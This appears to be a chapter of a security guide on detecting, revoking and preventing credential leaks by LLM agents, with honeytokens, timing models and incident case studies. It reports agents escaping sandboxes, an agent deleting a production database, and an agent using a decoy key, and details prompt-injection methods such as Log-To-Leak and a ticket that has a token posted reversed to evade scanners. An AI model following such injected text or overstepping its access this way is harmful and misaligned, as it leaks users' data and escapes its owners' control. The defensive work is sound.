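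Use of a honeytoken is strong evidence of compromise because no legitimate task needs it. Suppose one session in 10,000 is compromised, half of the compromised sessions use the honeytoken, and one harmless session in a million does. The owner would then receive about 50 real alerts for each false one.

Some uses of a decoy are harmless, however. A secrets scanner that tests whether credentials work will set off the alert, so the owner has to exclude the decoys from the scanner's live checks. A legitimate agent can also use a decoy. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the one it found on the debugging page instead, and the gateway revoked its access. An overeager support agent looking for wider rights might do the same. The owner would still want to know, but should begin with a response that is easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's gateway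 blocked only the client that used the decoy, for 15 minutes.

The main advantage of planted credentials over scanning is that the alert does not depend on how the credential leaked. A thief may receive the key encoded, in pieces or through a supplier's log, but has to send the original key to the service to use it. The security company Dragos used this to look for theft at AI providers, where a customer cannot scan. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos put different fake secrets in each of about two million prompts, and attackers later used some of those sent to three of the providers.

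### How many decoys to plant

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance of detecting an attacker who takes one credential at random:

P(detect) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the attacker can see, *k* is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. The first factor is the probability of picking a decoy. In the researchers' own test, the detector found 99% of single leaked decoys, so β was 1%.

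If the support company's table contained 2 real credentials and 6 decoys, an attacker who tried one at random would have a 6/8 × 0.99, or 74%, chance of being detected. With 18 decoys, the chance would be 89%. If the attacker tried two different credentials, the chance would be 96% even with 6 decoys, assuming the detector's misses are independent. The alert might still come too late, because the first credential tried would be real a quarter of the time.

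All of this assumes that the attacker cannot tell the credentials apart. If one row of the table is labelled "chat service" and the attacker can see that the company's replies come from that service, they would take that token and ignore the rest. The chance of detection would then be zero, no matter how many decoys there were for other services. Even an attacker who could rule out only five of the six decoys would be choosing among two real credentials and one decoy, which would lower the chance of detection to 1/3 × 0.99, or 33%.

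The owner can make this harder by planting decoys for the same services as the real credentials and removing labels that show which credentials are in use. If the harness keeps every real credential out of the model's context, *m* is zero for an attacker who works through the model, and the formula gives 99%.

### Decoys in real intrusions

Grafana Labs, a software company, detected an intrusion this way in 2025. The attacker exploited a misconfigured automated workflow on GitHub to extract credentials and encrypted them before taking them, so a text scanner would probably not have recognised them. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens*, the attacker then ran TruffleHog to see which credentials worked. TruffleHog tested a planted AWS key by sending a request to Amazon, which set off an immediate alert and led the company to the point of entry. Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply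 chain attack* reports that the attacker still used real credentials to open four private repositories, but changed no code and reached no customer data.

The same incident illustrates how attackers might avoid decoys. Grafana Labs notes that TruffleHog recognises the free versions of such tokens without contacting Amazon, so a free token would not have raised the alert. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) models intruders who can pay to check whether a credential is fake. Under some conditions in the model, cheaper checks mean that intruders trigger fewer decoys but attack real resources no less often. Fewer honeytoken alerts are therefore not good evidence that attacks have become rarer.

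Some attackers skip such checks. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an automated campaign that collected decoy AWS keys from a group of fake servers in August and September 2026. The campaign also searched for the configuration files of AI tools, including the file where the coding tool Cursor stores its MCP settings. In two of the thefts, the thief tried the keys on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. Amazon denied those requests because the decoys' policy forbade all actions. The servers existed only to attract attackers, so the campaign is evidence of how quickly thieves use stolen keys, but not of how often a decoy among real credentials would catch them.

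Attackers' own AI agents also touch decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* tested agents running on ARTEX, software that attackers use to direct teams of AI agents. The agents had limited access to a copy of an AWS environment containing nine decoys. They touched at least one decoy in all 59 runs, and the median time to the first touch ranged from about 1.5 to 12.6 minutes, depending on the model. They still reached an objective in 11 runs. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the environment. Its agents were also exploring an entire account, whereas a hijacked support agent that reads one table would have far fewer chances to touch a decoy, which is another reason to put one in that table.

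### Blocking an agent that reads a decoy

A honeytoken can also stop an agent if a checkpoint blocks any text that contains it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys with inference hooks, a feature for business customers. These hooks let security teams inspect prompts and tool calls before Claude processes them (Constantin, *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, 2026). The owner plants random strings in places the agent should never reach, such as folders outside its sandbox. If the agent reads one, the string becomes part of the next prompt, and the hook returns an error instead of passing the prompt to the model.

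Anthropic tested honeytokens on recorded sessions from an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the evaluation, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. According to *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026), agents escaped in 1,294 of 1,753 sessions, and honeytokens would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those, or 93%.

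That result comes from replaying old sessions, so it cannot show what the agents would have done after the error. Anthropic warns that an agent whose helper agents fail in this way may try to get around the block, for instance by encoding the text. The block also comes after the agent has left its sandbox, and it does not undo any damage the agent has already done.

These blocking strings also need protection. If an attacker learned one and put it in a support ticket, every prompt containing that ticket would fail until the owner removed the ticket or replaced the string.

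## How much time detection saves before a credential is revoked

A stolen token keeps working after a scanner or honeytoken raises an alert, until someone reads the alert, works out which credential leaked and revokes it with the service that issued it. A faster detector starts this work sooner but does not shorten it, so the time saved depends on how much of the delay came from detection.

### From the compromise to the end of access

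In the example that introduced the detection and exposure windows, the support agent posted the chat token at 09:01 and an engineer revoked it at 17:01. The table adds the steps in between, assuming that the owner scans the chat history once a day and that the thief used the token to open a session that lasts until an hour after the revocation.

| Event | Time | What would bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
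| Compromise: the agent reads the hostile ticket | 09:00 | – |
| First trace: the query for the credentials table enters the log | 09:00 | – |
| Leak: the agent posts the chat token | 09:01 | – |
| Alert: the daily scan finds the token | 14:30 | Scanning each reply at once |
| Recognition: an engineer understands what happened | 15:00 | An alert that identifies the token and the ticket |
| Revocation: the engineer cancels the token | 17:01 | A rehearsed procedure and the authority to use it |
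| End of access: the thief's session expires | 18:01 | Ending open sessions along with the token |

The thief has access for about nine hours. If a scanner read each reply as soon as the agent posted it, the alert would come at 09:01 and shorten that access by 5 hours 29 minutes, or 61%. The remaining 3 hours 31 minutes depend on the engineer and the chat service.

A denial log can sometimes let the response begin before anything has leaked. If the database refuses the agent's first query and the agent spends twenty minutes looking for another route to the credentials, an alert on that refusal gives an engineer those twenty minutes to stop the session. In the example above, the database allowed the query, so the denial log saves no time.

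With honeytokens, the response starts later because the alert comes only when the thief tries the decoy credential. The thief may also use real credentials, as happened at Grafana Labs. A honeytoken saves the most time when the theft would otherwise have gone unnoticed for weeks.

### Racing a thief who needs five minutes

Let *A* be the time from the leak to the thief's first use of the credential, *S* the interval between scans and *R* the time from the scan's alert to the revocation. If a leak is equally likely at any moment between two scans, the wait for the next scan averages *S*/2, which is 12 hours for a daily scan. The owner revokes the credential before its first misuse with probability

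P = (*A* − *R*)/*S*

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Against a thief who needs five minutes, a daily scan comes first in 5 out of 1,440 cases, or 0.35%, and that assumes the revocation takes no time. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to revoke the credential, the probability is zero. An instant alert does not change that, because the revocation still comes 25 minutes too late.

The next table also applies the formula to slower thieves. Its last four columns show how often the owner revokes the credential before its first misuse.

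| Set-up | Average time from leak to revocation | Misuse after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scan, 30-minute revocation | 12.5 hours | 0% | 2% | 23% | 98% |
| Daily scan, 1-minute revocation | 12 hours | 0.3% | 4% | 25% | 99.9% |
| Hourly scan, 30-minute revocation | 1 hour | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Instant alert, 30-minute revocation | 30 minutes | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
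| Instant alert, 1-minute revocation | 1 minute | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For an owner who scans daily, faster revocation cuts the 12.5-hour delay by only 29 minutes, while an instant alert cuts it by 12 hours. The remaining 30 minutes is all revocation time, and only automatic revocation is fast enough to stop a thief who takes five minutes to use the credential.

Faster detection can limit the damage even when a thief uses the token before it is revoked. If revocation takes 30 minutes after an alert, a thief who starts using the token five minutes after it leaks has 25 minutes of access with an instant alert, compared with an average of 12 hours 25 minutes with a daily scan. The shorter access helps a lot if the thief is reading conversations as they arrive or running up a bill on an AI service, but hardly at all if the thief copies the entire chat history in the first ten minutes.

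### How fast attackers use stolen credentials

Five minutes is a realistic figure for the time detection saves before a credential is revoked. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets with ARTEX, software for directing AI agents, which Tracebit tested against decoys. Such a secret lets a program sign in as a registered application, without a person logging in. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that one network address had been signing in to organisations' accounts with leaked credentials since 28 October. In one case the attackers took credentials and data from the victim's Azure cloud storage and misused the victim's AI services.

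Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company GitGuardian, describes the timing of one intrusion. Five minutes after starting its search, an agent had found a leaked secret, signed in with it and begun taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for credentials. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help. An alert on the failed requests would have given the owner less than half a minute to revoke the credential before the agent succeeded.

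Those five minutes are counted from the start of the search, which began some time after the secret leaked. The secret may have been on GitHub for months, giving even a daily scan many chances to find it. The case shows how little time an owner has once an attacker starts looking, but it is only one case, and it became known partly because it was so fast.

Decoys measure the time from theft to use more cleanly, and their results leave the owner less time to revoke the credential. hrbrmstr's fake servers recorded a time of ten seconds, which is too short for manual revocation and would be hard for most automatic systems to beat.

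Attackers don't need special software to find keys. GitGuardian surveyed roughly 45 frameworks, counting variants, for attacking with AI agents and found that only four included a secrets scanner, according to Help Net Security. The others relied on general abilities such as running shell commands and fetching web pages, which GitGuardian considers enough to find keys.

Larger thefts take longer but still fit between two daily scans. On 8 September 2026, Google reported a second-quarter attack in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents fixed their own faults and changed network addresses without an operator.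 A daily scan would have had at most a one in four chance of running during the theft.

The traffic in that attack looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. An alert for logins from unfamiliar addresses, which MITRE recommends for stolen tokens, might well have missed it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) adds that the credentials belonged to third parties. Even with perfect scanners on their own systems, the owners could have had no trace of the theft until someone used the credentials. Google had not yet seen an attack run from start to finish without people.

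An FBI report describes some intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security. An instant alert followed by a revocation that takes 30 minutes could interrupt such an attack if an early step triggers the alert.

### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Defenders are much slower. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days.

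These figures cover all kinds of intrusions at companies that called in Mandiant, with no separate figure for LLM integrations or stolen tokens. Even so, 14 days is about 4,000 times as long as five minutes, and no plausible difference between the two sets of cases would eliminate that gap. Noticing the intruder is probably still the slow step at most companies.

The median time to detect an intrusion was nine days when the company found it itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it, according to an excerpt on longform.social. Better monitoring probably explains part of the difference. Another part may arise because intrusions that a company can't detect without help are likely to be better hidden. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024.

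Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, for example one that deploys ransomware. Kutscher also reports that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An alert about a minor infection may therefore come only seconds before a serious attack, and Mandiant now advises treating such alerts as urgent. For the support agent, the equivalent would be a refused query on the credentials table, which does no damage itself but may come shortly before a query that succeeds.

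### Leaked credentials that nobody revokes

The longest delays come after detection. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and handling exposed secrets. Its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, an increase of 34%. The total rose because people published more code. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

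Commits written with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This does not show that the tool causes the leaks, because people who use it may be newer to programming or may build more software that needs keys for outside services. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a failure of the tool, since a developer decides what to accept and publish.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were confirmed to work. It blames set-up guides, many of which tell users to write keys directly into the file. As with any stolen token, a thief who finds such a file can bypass the model and both of the owner's records.

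GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had found and confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. More than half of these credentials were therefore exposed for over three years, and running a scan twelve hours sooner would have made no difference to them. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar finding from September that 474 leaked keys for GitHub apps still worked, some with administrator access.

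GitGuardian concludes, "The problem isn't detection. It's remediation." The 64% figure only partly supports this. GitGuardian's scanner had found the credentials, but the figure does not separate owners who ignored a warning from owners who never received one, and for the second group the problem was still detection. The company also has a commercial interest in persuading customers that they need help with both detection and remediation.

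*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), a GitGuardian article in The Hacker News, offers a plausible explanation for the delay. A security engineer can usually tell that a key is dangerous but not which services will fail without it. The developers who know are busy, and they have to investigate when an alert contains only a file path and a type of secret. Many of these requests end up in a backlog. The key stays valid because the certain harm of an outage outweighs the possible harm of a theft.

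Teams often shorten the backlog by handling only credentials that a live check has confirmed as valid. GitGuardian estimates that this misses 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic check exists for them. These secrets include passwords, private keys and tokens for a company's own systems. A database password in the support company's credentials table could easily be one of these, so its owner should rank it by what it gives access to.

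### Four incidents with published dates

Salesloft makes Drift, a chat tool that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Salesloft reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later took customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Google's investigators found that the intruder used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched the data for cloud keys and passwords. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use.

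The intruder deleted the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs still recorded them. The entries were hard to notice because they came from an application that the customers had approved, using a valid token. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, later dated the intrusion into its Salesforce account to 12–17 August. It learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, three days after the supplier's revocation had ended the intruder's access. Cloudflare then found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen support records and replaced them.

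WorkOS, which makes login software, had an internal tool that gave its sales staff access to customer records and support conversations. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an outside agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. No alert fired, but an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system after the copying had finished. WorkOS closed public access the same day and revoked or replaced the connected credentials by 31 October.

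Detection took five days, and revocation took at most about one more. An alert on the first login from outside could have come five days earlier. The agent had guessed a weak credential meant for local development, so no secret had to leak, and a scan of outgoing text would have found nothing. A limit on requests would have slowed the copying.

The logs showed what the agent had done but not who was behind it. WorkOS's first account, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, identified only the use of an AI-assisted attack framework. A security researcher who had been testing agents with ARTEX then came forward. One of the agents had escaped its test environment, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's timestamps and request details to the logs. Two days before this explanation appeared, Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount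 as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, had grouped the incident with thefts of AI access tokens, which is a reason to treat early accounts of such incidents with caution.

Northflank hosts other companies' software, including the environment variables that hold its keys. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reproduces the company's timeline. An alert from the security company Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, and engineers reviewed it within a minute. They applied a first network fix at 12:02 and two more fixes after that, the last at 13:05.

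This was extremely quick by the standards of M-Trends, but the attackers still had the keys they had already obtained. On 30 October Northflank told customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted every environment variable, and to replace all their keys. By then, customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank could not revoke keys that other companies had issued, so how long those keys stayed exposed depended on how quickly each customer read the message and acted on it. The company had not disclosed how long the attackers were inside before the alert.

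Only after the incident did Northflank turn on audit logs for all customers, including those on free plans. For a customer without them, the best evidence of misuse would have been the AI provider's usage and billing records. Misuse can stand out in these records. In two other cases that Wiz investigated, attackers used stolen credentials to make about 2.5 million calls to Amazon's AI service, costing about $100,000.

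Trigger.dev runs background tasks for other companies' software. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), published on 1 November, reported that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customer organisations. Trigger.dev had blocked the method of attack and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The announcement includes no times and does not identify who noticed the attack. A customer who received the email could not tell from the announcement how far back to search their logs, and would have had to ask or assume the longest possible exposure.

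In the Drift, Northflank and Trigger.dev cases, the credentials leaked from a supplier's systems, where the customer's scanners could not have found them. The customer's detection window is then mostly the time the supplier takes to notice the leak and send a warning. Customers can shorten it somewhat by monitoring how the credentials are used at the services that issued them. They should also make sure that suppliers' security warnings reach someone who can revoke a key at the weekend, since Trigger.dev published its announcement on a Sunday.

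### Choosing which step to speed up

The slow step differs between companies, and an owner can find theirs by timing a drill. An engineer creates a harmless but working token, has the agent post it in a test conversation, and records when the alert arrives, when someone understands it, when they revoke the token, and when the token stops working. Drills during office hours and at night usually give very different results.

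If the alert takes hours, speeding it up should come first. Scanning each reply as the agent sends it requires few resources relative to the time it saves. After that, most of the effort should go into making revocation faster. The owner needs a list of the services that use each credential, so that an engineer does not have to find out during an attack. The engineer on call also needs permission to revoke credentials without asking a manager.

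If a reply contains an exact token that the harness holds, a script can revoke that token within seconds. Pattern matches are less reliable, and revoking the wrong credential may stop a working service, so it is usually better to have a person decide in those cases. Credentials that expire quickly also limit the damage when people respond slowly.

### What to do once a credential has leaked

In The Hacker News, GitGuardian advises revoking the old credential "last, never first", after issuing a replacement, moving every service over to it and checking that they work. That is sensible for a key that has sat in a private repository with no sign of misuse. It is the wrong order when an attacker probably has the credential, because every minute spent on the replacement gives the attacker another minute of access. Northflank told its customers to revoke their existing keys first and then generate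 new ones.

If the support company revokes the credential first, the agent cannot post replies until it has a new token. An hour of slower customer service does much less harm than a stranger reading customers' conversations. If a credential is too important to revoke at once, the owner can often reduce its rights or restrict it to known network addresses while an engineer prepares the replacement.

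Organisations still have to revoke stolen credentials after fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. Microsoft closed a flaw in its Azure API Management service on 19 November 2026, after attacks on Norwegian energy companies. KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (2026) explains that the fix did not cancel the credentials attackers had already stolen. Those credentials still needed replacing in December.

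After the hostile ticket, the support company should work in this order:

1. Revoke the chat token at the chat service, and end any sessions that someone opened with it. Try the old token afterwards to confirm that the service rejects it. The query returned the whole credentials table, so the other credentials in it need the same treatment, starting with those that give the widest access.
2. Stop the agent's session and take the ticket out of the queue, keeping a copy of both. If the agent restarts with the ticket still waiting, it may follow the same instructions and leak the new token.
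3. Search the services' logs for every use of the leaked credentials, from the moment of the leak until the service began to reject them. The search should include the AI provider's billing records and any new accounts or tokens that the thief created, since those survive the revocation. If the date of the leak is unknown, the search has to go back as far as the logs do. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, while Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400.
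4. Replace the credentials. The new chat token should have only the rights the agent needs, and the harness should hold it without a copy in the credentials table. Before restarting the agent, the owner should also take away its database account's right to read that table.
5. Scan again for both the old and the new credentials, in replies, tickets, logs, backups and code. An old token in an unexpected place may reveal how far the leak spread. A new token anywhere outside the harness means that the leak is still open, and the engineer has to start again from the first step.

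## Why detection needs prevention behind it

After the hostile ticket, clean-up begins only once a stranger has read the chat token. Better alerts can start it sooner, but some attacks trigger no alert and others do their damage before anyone could respond. Only a check that blocks the action before it happens protects the owner from those attacks.

### Permissions too broad to refuse anything

A denial log records the limits an agent runs into, so an agent with few limits produces few entries. Such agents are common. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written their own rules allowing shell commands in advance. Of these users, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends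 these broad rules so that its classifier still checks the commands, but the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

A database can be just as permissive. In the General Analysis demonstration that Willison (2025) quotes, the assistant used a role that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows an account may read, so those rules did not block its query for the private tokens.

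An empty denial log can therefore mean that the agent behaved well or that nothing was off limits, which is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone. Logging is still useful, because the database may refuse calls that the harness allows, and a log of permitted calls helps an investigator after an incident.

An owner who fears that narrower permissions will break the agent can introduce them in two steps. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar suggests first running a policy engine in log-only mode, where it checks each tool call against a draft rule but doesn't block any. If the draft rule limits the support agent to the customer tables, the engine logs a query on the credentials table but lets it through. Once ordinary work no longer breaks the rule, the owner can start enforcing it.

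Row-level security can also limit the query for four thousand home addresses. For each ticket, the harness could open a database session that can read only the rows of the customer who wrote the ticket, so the query would return one address. Databases often enforce such rules by leaving out the forbidden rows without raising an error. The denial log would then stay empty even though the rule had withheld the other addresses, so the owner should log the query too.

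### An attack made of permitted calls

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built an attack that needs no forbidden action. The attacker runs an MCP server that the owner has already enabled, perhaps for a useful tool. The server also offers a tool for saving logs. Instructions in a tool description lead the agent to finish the user's task, then call the logging tool before replying. The call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's planned reply.

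The instructions contain four elements: when to make the call, which tool to use, an official-sounding reason such as an audit requirement, and a statement that the step is mandatory. On GitHub tasks with GPT-4o, the best wording with all four elements succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 12% for the best wording that only named the tool and ordered its use.

The main test used 555 tasks on five MCP servers and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 could not produce valid tool calls for two servers, which left 18 model-server pairs. Across those pairs, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and 77% to 96% of the information it sent was accurate.

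Most users would have seen a normal result. In 16 of the 18 pairs, the share of tasks completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points. In the other two, both with GPT-5, completion fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on the mapping service Mapbox. However, in six of the 16, the agents completed only 11% to 22% of tasks even without the attack, so completion could not have fallen far.

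Current models may resist the attack better than these four, but a model that refuses to send out a password might still comply with a request to save an audit record, because that request looks like ordinary company policy. The attack also worked in two products with somewhat newer models, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Hu and colleagues tried only one configuration of each.

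No refusal appears in the log because the attack assumes that the harness permits the logging call. A secrets scanner finds nothing either, unless the request or the response happens to contain a credential. Checking the tool descriptions did little good in the tests:

- DataSentinel, a detector of prompt injection, passed all 100 of the malicious descriptions.
- Another detector flagged 91 of the 100, but also 136 of 159 ordinary descriptions. Honest descriptions also instruct the model on when to call a tool, so the two kinds look alike.
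- IPIGuard, which checks calls against a graph of how they depend on each other, still let the attack succeed in 60% of GPT-4o's runs on GitHub, compared with 63% without a defence.

Shavit's audit, which flags calls outside a plan, might have a similar weakness. The model that writes the plan receives the list of tools. If that list includes tool descriptions, a poisoned description could lead the model to add the logging call to the plan.

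A log that preserves the order of calls could still reveal the attack. Hu and colleagues point to an extra call made after the task's last necessary one, with arguments taken from the user's request and another server's response. A single such call is weak evidence, because agents often finish by saving a report or posting a summary, but a pattern across sessions would be better evidence. If 80% of sessions end with a call to the same tool, whatever the user asked for, the owner should find out why. To count these calls, the owner needs the names of MCP tools, but Claude Code leaves out the names of user-configured ones by default.

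The count would expose the attack only after many disclosures. To prevent them, the harness could require separate approval whenever a call would pass one server's data to another. Hu and colleagues recommend such controls but did not test them.

### The support ticket with nothing refused

The same thing can happen to the support agent without a malicious tool. Suppose its database account can read every table, and the hidden text in the ticket includes a request to write the chat token backwards.

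| Step | Why nothing refuses it | What the owner's two records contain | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the ticket | Reading tickets is its job | Nothing | Nothing, if the agent is to do its job |
| It queries the credentials table | Its account can read every table | No refusal | An account limited to the customer tables |
| The model receives the tokens | The harness passes on all results | A finding, if a scanner checks tool results | Redacting the results first |
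| The agent posts the reversed token | It may post any reply | No refusal, and no match in the reply | A person's approval, if they recognised the token |
| The thief uses the token from another computer | The token works from any address | Nothing | A token that works only from the harness's address |

A scan of tool results could find the credentials in the third step, but an alert alone would not stop the reply. Limiting the database account's permissions is the most dependable fix in the table because it works however the attack is disguised, without anyone having to recognise it. It also protects the other credentials in the table.

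If a token leaks anyway, a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with it. If the chat token expired after ten minutes and the harness renewed it automatically, a thief who took five minutes to start using a stolen token would have at most five minutes left, which is still enough to copy part of the chat history. McKerchar describes a stricter arrangement, in which a person approves a request on their own device and the software receives a token valid only for that transaction. This suits rare, risky actions better than the replies the support agent posts all day.

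An ordinary list of approved outbound destinations would not block these two attacks, because it would include both the chat service through which the reversed token leaves and the enabled server through which the Log-To-Leak data leaves. Such a list does stop a hijacked agent from contacting an unknown server. It would also stop the translation tool from copying replies to a stranger if the tool ran inside the owner's network. However, the list is hard to maintain for an agent that browses the web or tries new services, because that agent cannot work with a short list.

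McKerchar proposes a more flexible limit for credentials. A proxy keeps a fingerprint of each secret, records the first address that receives it, and blocks attempts to send it anywhere else, so nobody has to write the list by hand. This works only if the first use is legitimate. If the agent had never sent a particular credential from the table anywhere, the thief's destination would become the approved one. The proxy also wouldn't recognise the reversed token.

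### Keeping credentials away from the model

Once a secret enters the model's context, it can spread to the conversation history, execution logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. A scan that finds the secret in the agent's reply may keep it from the attacker but cannot remove those copies. The risk depends on who holds the copies. A model provider with a strict contract is much less of a threat than the person who wrote the ticket, and some owners will accept that exposure. But each copy gives someone another chance to steal the credential later.

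Scanning tool results before the model reads them avoids the problem for credentials that the scanner recognises. A more reliable method is never to give the agent the credential at all. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a vault that works as follows:

1. The owner stores a credential in the vault and links it to one service, such as GitHub.
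2. The agent's code makes a request through a named connector, without a credential.
3. A separate component adds the credential if the request is going to the linked service.
4. The response returns to the agent, which has never held the credential.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial version, Corvic Security Vault, by running code where an agent's code would run. All 16 checks had the expected outcome. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault was supplying a working credential. The code could not find that credential in its 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request it had prepared. It also could not reach the internal services through which cloud machines obtain credentials.

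Where the vault sends the credential matters just as much. McKerchar warns that a compromised agent may be able to direct a general-purpose proxy to the attacker's server, and the proxy would then send the credential there. Kenney and colleagues tested for this with three public services that return a copy of whatever they receive. None of the copies contained the credential.

A different connector, for an economic data service, failed because the service requires its key in the web address and the vault was set up to send it in a header. The service rejected the request, and no credential leaked. The researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks.

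The results are good evidence that the vault separates the agent from its credentials in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about attacks. No attacker tried to defeat the vault, and no hijacked agent tried to misuse a connector. The researchers also work for the company that makes the vault, ran only 16 checks, and did not test redirects, in which a service forwards a request to another address.

A vault would not have protected the support company from the original ticket, because the chat token leaked from a copy in the credentials table. Someone would have had to find and delete that copy, which is a job for a secrets scanner. A hijacked agent can also misuse a service without seeing its credential, for instance by posting customers' addresses through the chat connector. Kenney and colleagues rated the threat from connectors with excessive rights at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15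 with it. These ratings are their own judgements, but it makes sense that much of the threat remains, because hiding a credential does not reduce what it permits.

An owner can also stop the agent from writing its own requests to the most sensitive services. With what McKerchar calls a sealed tool, the agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program makes a fixed request. This makes the agent less flexible, because a developer has to define every operation in advance. The support agent needs only a few operations, such as looking up an invoice or posting a reply, so it would lose very little.

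### Harm that is complete in one call

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to the founder, quoted in PC Gamer, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, using an unrelated token that had full authority over the hosting provider's interface.

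The provider, Railway, required no confirmation for the call that deleted the database, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The backups were on the same volume as the live data and were deleted with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

A denial log might have recorded the credential mismatch as a failed call. But agents often get login errors, and an engineer would have had to recognise this one as a warning and stop the agent before its next step. After that step, the log could only help explain what had happened.

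Detection is more useful when someone can reverse the harm, which was partly possible here. PC Gamer reports a "happy ending" with Railway's help, but customers had already been through the outage. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier. A disclosure is harder to reverse, because nobody can take back four thousand addresses once a stranger has seen them.

The deletion would have failed if the token had covered only the test environment, or if the provider had kept deleted volumes for a day before erasing them. An inline block such as auto mode's classifier, which by default refuses many actions that cause irreversible loss, could also have stopped it. Anthropic has since added hard denies, which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. These include sending code or secrets outside the company, and administrators can add their own rules.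 The classifier still has to identify an action as a hard deny.

The other common way to block an action is to require a person's approval, but Anthropic's study of paid testers showed how weak this can be. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare, irreversible ones. The person should confirm with a passkey or a code that is valid only for that request. This prevents the agent from faking an approval or reusing an old one, but the person may still approve the request without reading it.

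The same protection should cover changes to the agent's own tools and permissions. Without it, one successful injection could install a malicious tool that stays active in every later session.

### The case for expecting compromise

Prevention fails too. McKerchar cites tests of 12 defences against prompt injection in which human attackers got past every one. Agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes without anyone instructing them to. Supabase wrapped its query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, but found that these measures only reduced the risk. Its main advice is to keep agents away from production data, but a support agent cannot follow that advice. Some failures are more mundane, as when Patchwork's denials had no effect for two months.

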